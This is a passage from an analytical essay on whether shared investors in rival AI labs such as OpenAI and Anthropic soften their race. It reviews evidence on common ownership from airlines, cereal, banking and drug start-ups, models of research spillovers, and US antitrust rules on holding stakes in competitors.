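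A shared director could ask for a specific safety test and, unlike most shareholders, see the results. But the director would also learn how close each lab was to its next model, and the race could speed up if either lab's managers learned of the other's progress. Investors would struggle to place such a director at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board.

### The next funding round

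In return for funding a private company, venture investors usually get seats on the board, preferred shares that put them ahead of other owners when the company pays out, and the power to veto some major decisions, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). Through the board, they can replace the chief executive or change the budget. They can also refuse to join the next funding round, and some venture firms with stakes in competing start-ups have withheld money from the one that was behind.

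An investor could use the same power to ask for safety. It might pay half its money immediately and the rest only after outside evaluators had tested the lab's next model. Most of the money in Amazon's agreement with OpenAI similarly depends on conditions, which may include a stock-market listing. That condition would reward commercial progress, but a similar deal could include one about safety.

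The lab can turn down such terms if other investors offer money without them. Fan and Nguyen describe venture firms competing to get into AI deals and following the leading firms for fear of missing out. Anthropic could easily have replaced Altimeter's reported $2 billion because it was a small part of what the lab has raised. Amazon would be harder to replace because it offers far larger sums and the computing power that labs need.

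Investors would gain power if money became scarce. When a start-up has to raise money at a lower valuation, new investors may demand a new board that they control. Investors therefore have the least power during a boom, when labs have the most money to race. They also lose power once a lab has listed its shares and can raise money from the public. Index funds cannot threaten not to invest, since they have to buy what is in the index.

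OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 showed that investors can influence a lab without controlling its board. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. A day later, the board reportedly wanted him back because of pressure from investors and employees. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and nearly 670 of its 700 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, with a new board.

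The employees' threat makes it hard to tell how much the investors' pressure achieved alone. The investors' pressure didn't favor caution. According to one source cited by Fan and Nguyen, Altman was on the side that favored commercialization, while his opponents on the board favored OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

### Information rights and the fear of leaks

An investor who asks a lab for a safety measure needs to know whether the lab has adopted it, but many investors would have trouble finding out. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI gives certain financial data only to backers who have invested more than a set amount, and small investors in big start-ups rarely have rights to information. Even full financial accounts would not show how carefully a lab had tested a model.

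Labs have good reason to limit what they tell shared investors. Michael Torosian, a lawyer at Baker Botts, calls leaked information "the real risk" of backing rivals, and some start-ups have discussed enforcing confidentiality agreements. Venture firms sometimes assign different partners to competing companies and forbid them to share what they learn. This protects the companies' secrets, but it stops the firm from comparing two labs' precautions or noticing that one has broken a promise to slow down.

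Start-ups can also influence their investors, because founders can make an investor regret backing a rival. Andreessen Horowitz already owned part of Ambience Healthcare when it invested in a competitor, Abridge, which makes note-taking software for doctors. Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, met Ambience's leaders to reassure them, and the firm then co-led Ambience's next funding round.

In October 2024, OpenAI reportedly asked investors in its funding round not to back certain rivals, including Anthropic. If it did, the request did not keep the two labs' investors separate, since dozens now back both OpenAI and Anthropic.

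### Asking for safety in particular

Weak pay incentives and silent owners reduce managers' effort in general. This might slow a lab down, which in Gan's model makes it safer as long as safety knowledge keeps growing. But managers who want to avoid hard work may also skip difficult safety tests. An owner who wants a particular precaution has to ask for it in meetings, work through directors, attach conditions to funding, or tie part of executives' pay to safety instead of weakening their incentives overall.

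Other shareholders are likely to support precautions that protect their own lab's value, such as better security against model theft. A theft would hurt the lab's investors whether or not they also owned its rivals. A shared owner could use selective omission in a way that benefits safety, by openly pressing for better security while saying nothing about beating the other lab to a launch.

Persuading a lab to slow down alone is harder. If it is moving at the speed that suits its investors, slowing down would cost them money, and founders and single-lab funds will resist. They might agree if every rival slowed down too. Hemphill and Kahan ask what a common owner could contribute to such an arrangement that managers or consultants could not. A common owner of AI labs might be able to check that the labs were keeping their promises, but only if they let it see their unreleased models.

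Index managers could start by asking labs about risk oversight, a topic they already discuss with other companies. Of the 954 meetings that Vanguard held with companies in the 2017 voting season, 14% covered how the board oversees risk. In such a meeting, Vanguard could ask a lab's directors who has the power to stop a dangerous training run. It would not need to know how fast the lab should develop AI to ask this.

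## Does common ownership soften competition in other industries?

Nobody has measured whether shared owners slow AI labs down. The evidence on whether they soften competition comes from older industries, especially US airlines. The US government publishes data on fares and passengers by route, and economists can treat each route as a separate market. An airline faces different rivals on different routes, and some of those rivals share more of its owners than others, so economists can compare its fares under different amounts of common ownership.

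### Airline fares

*Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) reported what may be the first evidence that shared owners raise prices. It used about 1.3 million quarterly observations from 2001 to 2014, each giving one airline's average fare on one route.

They first measured how concentrated the routes were. The average HHI was about 4,600, roughly what a route with two equal airlines would score. According to Ederer and Tecu, counting shared owners with the MHHI added about 2,000 points on average in 2014. Under the 2010 US merger guidelines, regulators presumed a merger was harmful if it added more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market. The ownership links added about ten times that threshold, but only if airlines behave as the theory predicts.

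To find out whether they do, Azar and colleagues estimated how fares moved with concentration:

$$\ln(\text{fare}) = a \cdot \text{HHI} + b \cdot \Delta + \text{controls}$$

Here Δ is the part of the MHHI that comes from shared owners. The controls account for each airline's usual fare on each route and anything that affected all fares in a given quarter, such as a recession.

Their estimates of b ranged from 0.149 to 0.219, depending on the other controls. Both indices run from 0 to 1 in this equation, so a 2,000-point increase in common ownership is an increase of 0.2, which is associated with fares 3% to 4.5% higher. A working-paper version, *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017), estimated the total effect on fares on the average route at 3% to 7%. The industry's average net profit margin in 2015 was 4%.

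Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose. They would have risen if investors had bought shares in several airlines because they expected demand and fares to rise. Most of the effect came from an airline's average common ownership across all its routes, not from differences between routes. This weakens the objection that fund managers know nothing about the fare from Atlanta to Boston, because they would only need to affect how hard the whole company competes.

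The strongest test used BlackRock's 2009 merger with Barclays Global Investors, another large asset manager. Airline shares made up a small part of both portfolios, so expectations about air fares are unlikely to have motivated the deal. Azar and colleagues took the two firms' portfolios from before the announcement and calculated how much combining them would increase common ownership on each route. Fares later rose more on routes with a larger calculated increase.

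This test suggested that common ownership as a whole raised fares by 10% to 12%. But the merger raised average fares by only about half a percent. The larger estimate is an extrapolation from the merger's small change in common ownership to a much bigger one, and it assumes the effect on fares continues at the same rate.

### The problem with market shares

The main objection is that the MHHI depends on market shares, which themselves depend on prices. Suppose two airlines each carry half the passengers on a route, and λ is 0.5 in both directions. The ownership part of the index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 2,500 points. If one airline then cuts its fares and increases its share to 80%, the ownership part falls to 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or 1,600 points, although λ has not changed.

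Average fares and measured common ownership have both fallen, though no investor has bought or sold a share. An economist who looked only at these numbers might conclude that common ownership keeps fares high. But if an airline with 20% of the passengers cuts its fares until it has half of them, the ownership part rises from 1,600 points to 2,500, which might suggest that common ownership lowers fares. Including the HHI as a separate term does not solve the problem, because the HHI also depends on market shares.

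Kennedy and colleagues add that the index may be misleading even if economists correct for this feedback. In their example of two firms with different costs, two patterns of ownership produce the same MHHI of 6,000 but different prices. Other changes in ownership raise the price while lowering the MHHI. They also rebuilt the airline data independently and got a similar correlation, with a b of 0.182 compared with 0.194 in Azar and colleagues, so the two sides disagree only about what causes it.

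In *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi tried to separate the effect of ownership on fares from the effect of market shares. They first combined real market shares with made-up ownership and found a large correlation with fares. They then combined real ownership with market shares fixed at one quarter's values, and the correlation disappeared. They concluded that market shares had produced the original result, which was probably spurious.

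Azar, Schmalz and Tecu defended their original study in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry”* (2022). They argue that frozen market shares fail as a test because airlines enter and leave routes. If two airlines have 50% each and one leaves, the frozen version sets the leaver's share to zero and keeps the other's at 50%, so the shares no longer add up to 100%. The measure of common ownership also drops because there are fewer airlines. Fares often rise when an airline leaves a route, so this flaw could hide a real link between common ownership and high fares.

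Their corrected version follows changes in λ only for pairs of airlines that served a route in two consecutive quarters, then adds up those changes over time. It has almost no correlation with market shares but a clear positive one with fares. When they used only the variation in the MHHI that this version explains, b rose to between 0.235 and 0.331, so market shares had made the original estimate too low. At the new values, 2,000 points of common ownership go with fares that are about 5% to 7% higher.

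This is a good answer to the frozen-share test, but it does not show that shared owners cause high fares, because investors may still choose airlines for reasons connected with future fares. Azar and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the BlackRock merger to address it. Kennedy and colleagues object that the merger test also uses market shares, which determine how much each route's index would change.

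### Bankrupt airlines and voting rights

In half of the quarters studied, at least one major airline was bankrupt. The original study assumed that shareholders kept their usual control over a bankrupt airline and their claim on its profits. Dennis and colleagues found a much weaker correlation between common ownership and fares when they assumed that shareholders lost either one.

BlackRock's *Common Ownership Data Is Incorrect* (2019) adds that index funds do not own shares in bankrupt companies and sometimes do not buy them back until months after the bankruptcy ends. United Airlines left bankruptcy in February 2006 but did not rejoin S&P's indexes until October. BlackRock had an interest in discrediting the study, but anyone can check these dates.

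Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, replies that the result gets stronger when bankruptcy periods are left out and disappears when only bankrupt airlines are counted. This would be expected if shareholders influence healthy airlines but not bankrupt ones. Setting shareholders' control to zero during bankruptcy also creates sudden swings in measured common ownership and ignores the creditors who take over, some of whom may be the same institutions. Leaving these periods out seems the better test because it avoids guessing who controls a bankrupt company.

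The dispute over voting rights is harder to settle. Large investors report how many of their shares they can vote, and the original study used these reports to measure control. Dennis and colleagues found that institutions fill in the reports inconsistently. When they assumed that every share brings influence, whether or not the investor reports a right to vote it, the link between common ownership and fares was no longer statistically significant. Azar and colleagues consider the official reports more accurate than this assumption. Neither side has direct evidence of how much control each investor had.

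### Estimating how airlines behave

Economists can avoid the MHHI by estimating how firms set their prices. In the airline industry, they first use ticket sales to estimate how readily passengers switch airlines when fares change. They then calculate the fares airlines would charge if each cared only about its own profit, and if each also valued its rivals' profits. Given reasonable assumptions about costs, they can compare both sets of fares with actual fares to see which fits better.

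Kennedy and colleagues did this for 2,017 busy routes from 2011 to 2014. They multiplied every λ by a scaling factor τ, so a τ of 0 means airlines ignore their rivals' profits and a τ of 1 means they follow the theory exactly. They estimated τ at −0.45, which was not statistically different from 0 but was statistically different from 1, so they could reject the full theory.

The estimate is imprecise. Its p-value is above 0.20, which implies a standard error of at least 0.35 and a 95% confidence interval that extends to at least 0.24. Airlines could have given their rivals about a quarter of the theoretical weight without this study detecting it. The model also implies that longer flights cost less to operate, which Kennedy and colleagues call an anomaly.

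Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2021), in *Research on the Competitive Consequences of Common Ownership*, prefer a study by Park and Seo because it used more of the data and more standard methods. Park and Seo found that common ownership raises airline fares and that longer flights cost more.

Kennedy and colleagues also ran simpler tests that replaced the MHHI with the average λ on each route. A basic comparison again linked common ownership to higher fares. But when they used only the ownership changes they could attribute to the BlackRock merger or to airlines joining the Russell 1000 stock index, common ownership was linked to lower fares. They treat this as a check on the original study rather than a good estimate of the effect, because the method leaves out many of the interactions between airlines that the theory predicts.

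The reversal may have occurred because both sources of change involve investors with very broad portfolios. Azar and Vives linked ownership across industries to lower fares, and neither the original study nor Kennedy and colleagues accounted for such ownership.

Azar and Ribeiro (2021), in *Estimating Oligopoly with Shareholder Voting Models*, studied airlines from 2015 to 2017, when no major airline was bankrupt. In their model, managers own a few shares in their own airline and would maximise its profit if left alone. Unhappy shareholders can penalise them, for example by voting against them, and the penalty grows with the number of votes. Managers therefore give shareholders' interests more weight when ownership is concentrated.

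Azar and Ribeiro's model avoids one of the theory's stranger predictions, that λ can be close to 1 even when no investor has enough votes to influence a manager. In their model, managers whose shareholders are all small would mostly maximise their own firm's profit.

Azar and Ribeiro reject both extremes. Managers gave significant weight to their shareholders' other holdings, but substantially less than the full theory predicts. For the end of 2017, they estimate the effects of each kind of ownership as follows:

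| Ownership counted | Average fare | Passengers | Airline profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in several airlines | +10.7% | −15.6% | +16.3% |
| Shares in airlines and other industries | −6.3% | +8.5% | +7.4% |
| Both | +4.0% | −8.2% | +24.4% |

A later study could no longer reject the idea that airlines maximise only their own profit when it left out ownership across industries and assumed, as Kennedy and colleagues had, that every airline gives shareholders' wishes the same weight. This may explain why Kennedy and colleagues found no effect. But that explanation depends on how the later study models ownership across industries, which it treats as if it reduced an airline's costs. The study describes this approach as a first step toward a fuller model.

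Azar and Ribeiro estimate that if only the Big Three had owned shares in several companies, fares would have been 1.9% lower than with no overlapping ownership. They attribute the higher fares to other shareholders. For AI labs, this suggests that an investor with large stakes in a few competitors would soften competition more than an index fund would.

### Cereal, banks and hospitals

Evidence from breakfast cereal supports the theory less strongly. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson estimated how cereal makers set prices and found that the prices were better explained by each firm maximizing only its own profit than by firms giving rivals' profits the full weight the theory implies. According to Ederer and Tecu, the study could not rule out a smaller positive weight. The cereal and airline evidence could therefore both fit a weight between zero and the full one.

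Researchers also disagree about banking. Azar, Raina and Schmalz found that banks with more common ownership paid lower interest on deposits. Grundl and Gramlich later found no significant correlation between common ownership and deposit rates. In an earlier version of their work, the effect could be positive or negative depending on how they set up the test. Kennedy and colleagues criticise the original banking study for trying to correct the circularity problem with variables that also depend on market shares.

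Other researchers have reported higher prices in the seed industry and in hospitals, according to a review by Ederer and Tecu. The review concentrates on studies that find harm, so counting the industries in it would exaggerate how often economists find an effect. Tecu is also an author of the airline study.

### Decisions to enter a market

Shared owners may have more influence over whether a firm enters a market than over the prices it charges there. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2025) studied drugs that only one company sold until their legal protection ended and makers of generic drugs could sell cheap copies. Ederer and Tecu report that generic makers were significantly less likely to enter when common ownership was higher.

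Even a modest λ can matter here. Suppose, hypothetically, that a brand-name drug earns $100 million a year. If a generic enters, prices fall, the brand earns $40 million and the generic earns $20 million. The brand loses $60 million, three times what the generic gains, so a generic maker that gives the brand's profit a weight λ above one third would stay out. An investor with equal stakes in both companies would prefer this, because entry would cut their combined profit by $40 million.

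A generic drug maker can challenge a brand-name company's patent to try to enter the market early. Xie and Gerakos also found that the two companies were more likely to settle these disputes when the same institutions owned shares in both. A settlement can delay the generic, though companies also settle to avoid legal costs.

Ruiz-Pérez (2019) compared entry and pricing in the airline industry. The data best fit a model in which airlines gave rivals' profits the full weight that common-ownership theory predicts when deciding which routes to enter, but ignored those profits when setting fares. If this is right, a study that takes the airlines on each route as given could find no effect on fares even though shared owners had kept competitors off the route.

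The difference matters for an AI race because some of a lab's decisions resemble an airline's decision to enter a route. Building a huge data center or starting to train a new frontier model is expensive and hard to reverse, and directors and investors are likely to discuss it. Setting a subscription price or deciding how long to test a model before release is more like setting a fare. Shared owners might therefore affect how many labs join the race and how much they build, but have little influence over precautions taken just before a launch.

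Fewer entrants could make a race safer, as they do in Gan's model. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already entered, and their shared owners cannot keep out a lab in which they own no shares. The comparison also rests on one study of airlines, and entering an airline route costs far less than entering frontier AI development.

### The whole economy

Koch, Panayides and Thomas compared many industries and found no robust link between common ownership and profitability, prices or other signs of weaker competition. One might expect a large, widespread effect to show up in such a comparison.

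Ederer and Tecu give this result little weight. Industries differ in their costs, customers and technology in ways that affect both profits and ownership. An industry with heavy common ownership might have low profits because demand is falling, and its profits might be even lower without the shared owners. This is a fair reason to doubt that the study rules out an effect, and to be equally wary of simple cross-industry comparisons that find one.

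Boller and Scott Morton instead studied share prices when a company joined the S&P 500, which increased common ownership among it and its competitors. Share prices rose by more than the overall market would explain, and they rose more where common ownership increased more. Investors apparently expected higher profits, but these could come from weaker competition, lower costs or better management, and share prices alone don't show which.

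Ederer and Pellegrino (2025) estimated the loss from common ownership across the whole economy. They combined data on who owns each listed US company with a measure of how similar the companies' products are, based on the companies' own descriptions. In their model, common ownership does the most damage when two firms have the same owners and sell close substitutes. If each shareholder's control over a company matches its stake, the estimated loss grew about ninefold between 1995 and 2021 as a share of total surplus, the combined benefit to consumers and producers.

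They also tried other assumptions about control, such as extra influence for the largest investors or managers who partly resist their shareholders. Under these assumptions, the loss in 2021 was between 3.5% and 13.2% of total surplus. The model assumes that firms act on their owners' wider interests, so these figures estimate the loss from common ownership if firms do this, but aren't evidence that they do.

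### How large a λ the evidence supports

The airline studies allow a rough estimate of λ in practice. In the original data, shared owners added an average of about 1,870 points to an HHI of about 4,640. They would have added 5,360 if λ had been 1 for every pair of airlines, so the average theoretical λ was about 0.35 (1,870 / 5,360).

In the model behind the MHHI, the average profit margin equals the index, on a scale from 0 to 1, divided by the price elasticity of demand. Kennedy and colleagues put this elasticity, the percentage by which air travel falls when all fares rise by 1%, at about 2.4. With no shared owners, the index is 0.46, so the margin is 0.46/2.4, or about 19% of the fare. Adding 0.19 to the index raises the margin to about 27%, which means fares rise by about 11% if costs and market shares stay the same.

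A smaller rise in fares implies that airlines apply only part of the theoretical λ. The table shows the weights implied by several possible fare increases. It then applies the same fraction to a λ of 0.22, the rough estimate of Anthropic's weight on OpenAI's profit if control equals ownership. The last column gives the racing hurdle in Gan's main scenario (the cut in hazard needed for a lab to wait another month) if all three labs had that reduced weight.

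| Fare increase from common ownership | Fraction of the theoretical weight | λ between airlines | λ between labs | Hurdle (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.25 |
| 3% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 6.8 |
| 7% | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 5.5 |
| 11% | 1 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 4.6 |

The conversion is crude, partly because it assumes that airlines choose how many seats to offer and let fares adjust, whereas the newer studies assume that airlines set fares. Azar and Ribeiro get a fare increase of almost 11% from airlines that apply much less than the full weight, so the table may overstate the λ behind a given rise in fares. The conversion also attributes the whole increase to shared owners, which critics of the original study would dispute.

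For prices, a λ between 0 and about 0.25 fits the airline evidence best, and the cereal study is consistent with a lower weight than the full theory predicts. λ could be near 0.25 only if the original airline findings are mostly right, and it could still be zero. The evidence on entry allows for a higher weight, perhaps as high as the theory predicts, but it comes from fewer studies. No evidence from these industries suggests that firms with shared owners behave as if they had merged, even where the formula puts λ close to 1.

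Common ownership may soften competition more or less among AI labs than among airlines. Azar and Ribeiro found that managers give more weight to their shareholders' other interests when ownership is concentrated, and a few companies own large parts of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the effect could be stronger. But if control depends on voting rights, the theoretical weight Anthropic puts on OpenAI's profits (λ) is close to zero, and so is any fraction of it.

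## Does common ownership slow innovation or redirect it?

An AI race is a contest in research, so evidence about research is more relevant than evidence about air fares. Unlike a price cut, research can help rivals as well as hurt them. A lab that finds a better way to train models takes customers from other labs, but those labs may also learn the method.

Suppose a research project would cost lab A $100 million and earn it $120 million, a net gain of $20 million. The project would also take $80 million of profit from lab B, but B would learn enough from it to save $30 million, leaving B $50 million worse off. A would go ahead if it gave no weight to B's profit, but not if its profit weight λ towards B were above 0.4. If B instead learned enough to save $100 million, it would gain $20 million overall, and a higher λ would make the project more attractive to A.

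### How much rivals must learn

López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, combine these two effects in a model of n identical firms. Each firm chooses how much to produce and how much research to do, and research lowers its costs. If firm i does an amount $x_i$ of research, its cost per unit depends on

$$x_i + \beta \sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

The spillover β is the fraction of a rival's research that benefits the firm. It ranges from 0, where each firm benefits only from its own research, to 1, where every firm benefits fully from all the research in the industry.

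A higher λ leads each firm to produce less, which keeps prices up. A firm that sells less also gains less from cutting its costs, so it does less research. But a firm with a higher λ also counts the savings its research brings to rivals, which is a reason to do more. When demand is a straight line, the second effect is larger if

$$\beta > \frac{1}{1+n}$$

The threshold falls from one third for two firms to a quarter for three and a fifth for four, because each discovery can help more rivals.

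The table applies the model to two firms, assuming that the price falls by $1 for each extra unit sold and that x units of research cost x².

| Spillover β | Change in research if λ rises from 0 to 0.2 | Change in research if λ rises from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7% | −17% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +4% | +10% |
| 0.8 | +13% | +31% |

In these examples, the firms always produce less when λ rises, so customers pay more even where research speeds up. If research is cheaper and spillovers are large enough, output can rise too.

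The threshold depends on the shape of demand. If each doubling of sales lowers the price by the same amount, two firms with a λ of 0.2 do more research when λ rises further only if β is above about 0.56. Under some demand curves that bend more sharply, common ownership reduces research at any β.

López and Vives prove that each firm's profit rises with λ, the weight it places on its rivals' profits, whether research rises or falls. Shared owners would therefore have no financial reason to object if their influence led labs that learn from one another to develop AI faster.

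### Research at listed companies

Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, looked for both effects among listed US companies. They measured how close two companies are in technology by comparing the kinds of patents they hold, and in products by comparing the industries they sell in. IBM and Intel score 0.76 for technology but 0.01 for products, while IBM and Apple score 0.64 for technology and 0.65 for products. The averages for all pairs are 0.038 for technology and 0.015 for products.

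Shared owners should want IBM to do more research that helps Intel, since the two hardly compete. IBM's research can also help Apple, but it can take sales from Apple too, so owners of both firms have one reason to want more of it and another to want less.

Antón and colleagues found no clear link, on average, between common ownership and research spending or patents. But the link was more positive where commonly owned companies used similar technology, and more negative where they sold similar products. An increase of one standard deviation in common ownership was associated with less innovation at about half the companies and more at the other half.

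These are correlations, so Antón and colleagues also tested for causation using BlackRock's merger with Barclays Global Investors, as the original airline study had. This test gave limited evidence that shared owners cause companies with related technology to produce more, or more valuable, patents. It showed no effect on research spending, and no robust evidence that shared owners cause direct competitors to innovate less. In the working paper, they wrote that their results persisted in this test, but in the published version of *Innovation*, they claim this for only some of the results.

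If patents rise while spending does not, companies are getting more from the same money. An antitrust economist would count that as a benefit, but in an AI race it could mean faster progress on the same budget.

Other studies disagree about the average effect. Ederer and Tecu cite He and Huang, who found that firms with large shared investors innovate more productively, and Chiao, Qiu and Wang, who found that common ownership goes with fewer patents, fewer citations and less research spending. Borochin, Yang and Zhang found that the direction depends on what kind of institution the shared owner is. These averages may conflict because the samples contain different mixes of pairs like IBM and Intel and pairs like IBM and Apple.

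### Do rival labs learn from one another?

OpenAI and Anthropic, like IBM and Apple, use similar technology and sell similar products. The effect of shared owners on their research therefore depends on how much each lab learns from the other.

López and Vives cite work by Bloom and colleagues on US companies from 1981 to 2001 as a rough benchmark. That work implies an average β between 0.4 and 0.5, though β varies widely by industry, and spillovers matter most in high-tech fields such as computers and drugs. Two labs with an average β would be above the threshold of one third, so shared owners would speed up their research if the model fits AI.

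López and Vives's model may not fit AI labs well, because its firms are not racing for a prize. If arriving early brings a large prize, each lab's research takes more from its rivals, so β would have to be higher before shared owners favored more research. The model also leaves out any danger from the research itself.

The time that rivals take to match a new model can be a misleading measure of β. A lab that catches up in three months may have learned from the leader, or it may have already been working on the same idea. In the second case, no knowledge has leaked, and a shared owner has paid for the same discovery twice.

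Labs can learn from rivals' published papers, from staff who change jobs and from the answers released models give. If labs guarded their methods more closely, β would fall and shared owners would be more likely to slow research down.

Spillovers also affect how much a head start is worth. If rivals can copy a discovery quickly, shared owners gain little from reducing competition between the labs, and they may want more research because every lab benefits. If discoveries stay secret, shared owners have more reason to hold the labs back, so common ownership should slow a race most in that case.

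Safety research may spread more easily than capability research, because a lab has less to lose by sharing it. Suppose a method for detecting dangerous behavior in a model costs $10 million to develop and is worth $6 million to each of three labs. A lab that gave no weight to the others' gains would not pay for it, but a lab with a λ above one third towards both others would, because it would count more than $4 million of their combined $12 million gain.

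Common ownership favors work on dangers that threaten all the labs. Shared owners have less reason to fund safety work that wins customers from rivals, so they could shift a lab's research towards preventing a catastrophe without reducing the total amount of research.

### Drug start-ups that share an investor

The nearest observed case of shared owners stopping a race comes from drug development. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Taylor, Li and Liu (2023) studied venture investors who had backed competing drug start-ups. According to Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, the study followed 1,045 projects in Phase I, the first stage of human trials, at 481 US start-ups funded by 764 venture firms. Of these start-ups, 39% shared a venture investor with a close competitor.

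In an earlier version of their study, Li, Liu and Taylor examine how start-ups respond when a competitor makes progress on a closely related drug. Start-ups that share an investor with that competitor are less likely than others to advance their own project or obtain more venture funding. This comparison is more informative about common ownership than a count of abandoned projects, because a start-up might give up when a rival pulls ahead even if they have no investor in common.

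In 2012, the venture firm NEA owned shares in two Boston start-ups, Intarcia and Rhythm Pharmaceuticals, both testing obesity drugs in Phase I. By December, Rhythm's drug had moved to Phase II. NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which gave up its obesity drug and turned to diabetes. Some venture firms appear to plan from the start to back several close competitors until one gains an edge, then cut off the others.

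Shared investors also steer lagging start-ups towards drugs that do not compete with the leader's, and the start-ups form alliances with large drug companies in those new areas. When a shared investor abandons a start-up, other venture firms often do not replace the lost funding.

The effects are stronger where research costs more, which suggests that investors want to avoid paying for the same work twice. They are also stronger where the drugs use similar technology and few other companies compete, which suggests that investors want market power for the surviving drug. Taylor and colleagues conclude that common ownership both benefits and harms society.

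A third explanation is that an investor in both companies knows more than an investor in only one. NEA could compare the two companies' prospects from the inside, and might have dropped Intarcia because it judged Rhythm's drug to be better.

To study the cost of innovation, Taylor and colleagues divided the number of drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in each category by the venture money invested in that category. Categories with more common ownership produced more approved drugs per dollar. The researchers do not claim that common ownership caused this. Investors may, for instance, back several start-ups in the categories where drugs are easiest to develop.

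Taylor argues that companies in a fierce patent race spend more on research than is good for society, and that a common owner can correct this. The AI safety argument has the same form, but the harm Taylor describes is wasted money.

### Start-ups that gain from a shared investor

Other evidence suggests that start-ups do better when they share an investor. Eldar and Grennan (2024), in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*, studied legal changes that let companies waive certain claims against investors with stakes in conflicting businesses. The changes took effect at different times, so they could compare start-ups before and after them. After the changes, venture firms invested in more start-ups within the same industry, and those start-ups raised more money, failed less often and were more likely to be sold successfully or go public.

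This does not necessarily contradict the drug study. Eldar and Grennan looked at start-ups in the same industry, many of which may not compete closely, while Taylor and colleagues looked at what happens to a start-up once a close rival has moved ahead. Shared investors could help most of their start-ups and still abandon those that fall behind a close rival.

The order in which start-ups receive funding may also matter. Leccese finds that start-ups raise more money and are more likely to receive another round if their investor had already backed another company in the same line of business. The company funded first does worse, unless the investor backed both in the same year. Sequoia, for example, backed OpenAI well before it backed Anthropic. If the pattern held for such large companies, their shared investors would tend to help Anthropic and hurt OpenAI.

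Grennan and Lowry (2024), in *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, welcome shared investors partly because such investors could speed up technological progress. That is a concern for anyone who wants a slower AI race. If shared investors help more labs survive and raise money, more labs will compete and each will move faster.

### From drug trials to AI

NEA stopped a duplicate project, but its decision did not delay Rhythm. An investor who treated AI labs the same way would cut off funding to the second-place lab without slowing the leader. This would save the investor money but might not change when the most dangerous system is built.

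The leader might still choose to slow down with fewer rivals behind it, as labs do in Gan's model. But if one of three labs closed, its money, chips and researchers could go to the other two. If all three had equal resources and the closed lab's were split evenly, each remaining lab would have 50% more and could use it to finish sooner.

Shared investors would also find it harder to stop an AI lab than a drug start-up. In the drug study, the effects are stronger where the investor has a larger stake. The venture firms that back both OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of either, and the labs could probably replace them.

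A lagging lab could change direction, as Intarcia did when it moved to diabetes. It might stop training its own frontier models and build medical software on the leader's model instead. That would take one competitor out of the race but also give the leader a new customer and more money for research.

Drug companies must also satisfy a safety regulator. Rhythm had to show the FDA that its drug was safe and effective however many competitors it had, so losing a rival gave it little room to change how carefully it tested. US AI labs need no such approval before they release a model, so rivalry can affect their testing much more. Removing a rival could therefore make a greater difference to safety than it does in drug development, though no regulator would make the surviving lab spend the extra time on tests.

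## When is it unlawful to hold shares in rival AI firms?

US law lets investors own shares in competing companies unless the holdings are likely to weaken competition. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US law on mergers, covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". An investor could therefore break the law with a minority stake, without asking either company to do anything. Section 7 can also apply when the companies each compete less without agreeing to, whereas Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement.

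### The investment-only exemption

Section 7 exempts investors who buy shares solely for investment and do not use them, by voting or otherwise, to lessen competition substantially. Both conditions matter because an investor can buy shares with no plan to influence anyone and start using them years later. In 1957, the Supreme Court ruled that the chemical company DuPont had violated section 7 through a 23% stake in General Motors that it had bought about forty years earlier. DuPont sold paint and fabrics to the carmaker and had used its position as a shareholder to win that business. Amazon and Alphabet similarly own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, but their shares carry almost no votes.

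In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), which enforce US antitrust law, explained how they read the exemption in a statement to the court hearing the coal case against the Big Three. According to Ederer and Tecu, the agencies rejected the fund managers' argument that passive minority investors have "bright line protection". The agencies said that an investor who buys shares solely for investment can still break the law by using them to harm competition. The harm need not come from a single purchase, so a fund that built up its stakes over many years can't defend itself by pointing out that each purchase was small.

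The agencies also endorsed index investing and ordinary discussions about how companies are run. They took no position on whether buying shares in competitors can be illegal if the investor never uses them to reduce competition. The current agencies would therefore be unlikely to challenge an index fund that owned 7% of both Anthropic and OpenAI and stayed quiet, though a state or a later administration might take a stricter view. Such a fund would also have little influence over how fast the labs moved.

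A second exemption concerns paperwork. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR), companies and investors must notify the agencies before they buy large amounts of voting shares. An investor who will hold no more than 10% of a company, solely for investment, does not have to file. FTC guidance says that any of the following suggests another purpose:

- holding a board seat, serving as an officer or nominating a director
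- proposing an action that needs shareholders' approval
- asking other shareholders for their votes
- competing with the company

A purchase that is exempt from filing can still violate section 7, and failing to file when required can be costly even if the purchase harms nobody. In 2016, the DOJ sued ValueAct, an activist investor that had bought shares in the oil-services companies Halliburton and Baker Hughes while they were planning to merge. The DOJ alleged that ValueAct intended to influence both companies and should have filed. ValueAct paid $11 million to settle.

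An investor who bought 5% of two labs to press them on safety would have the same problem, because the test is whether the investor intends to influence the company, whatever its reasons. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft would struggle to claim this exemption because they compete with the labs they invest in. But the filing rules cover voting shares, so they may not apply to Amazon's and Alphabet's Class N shares in Anthropic.

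### Seats on rival boards

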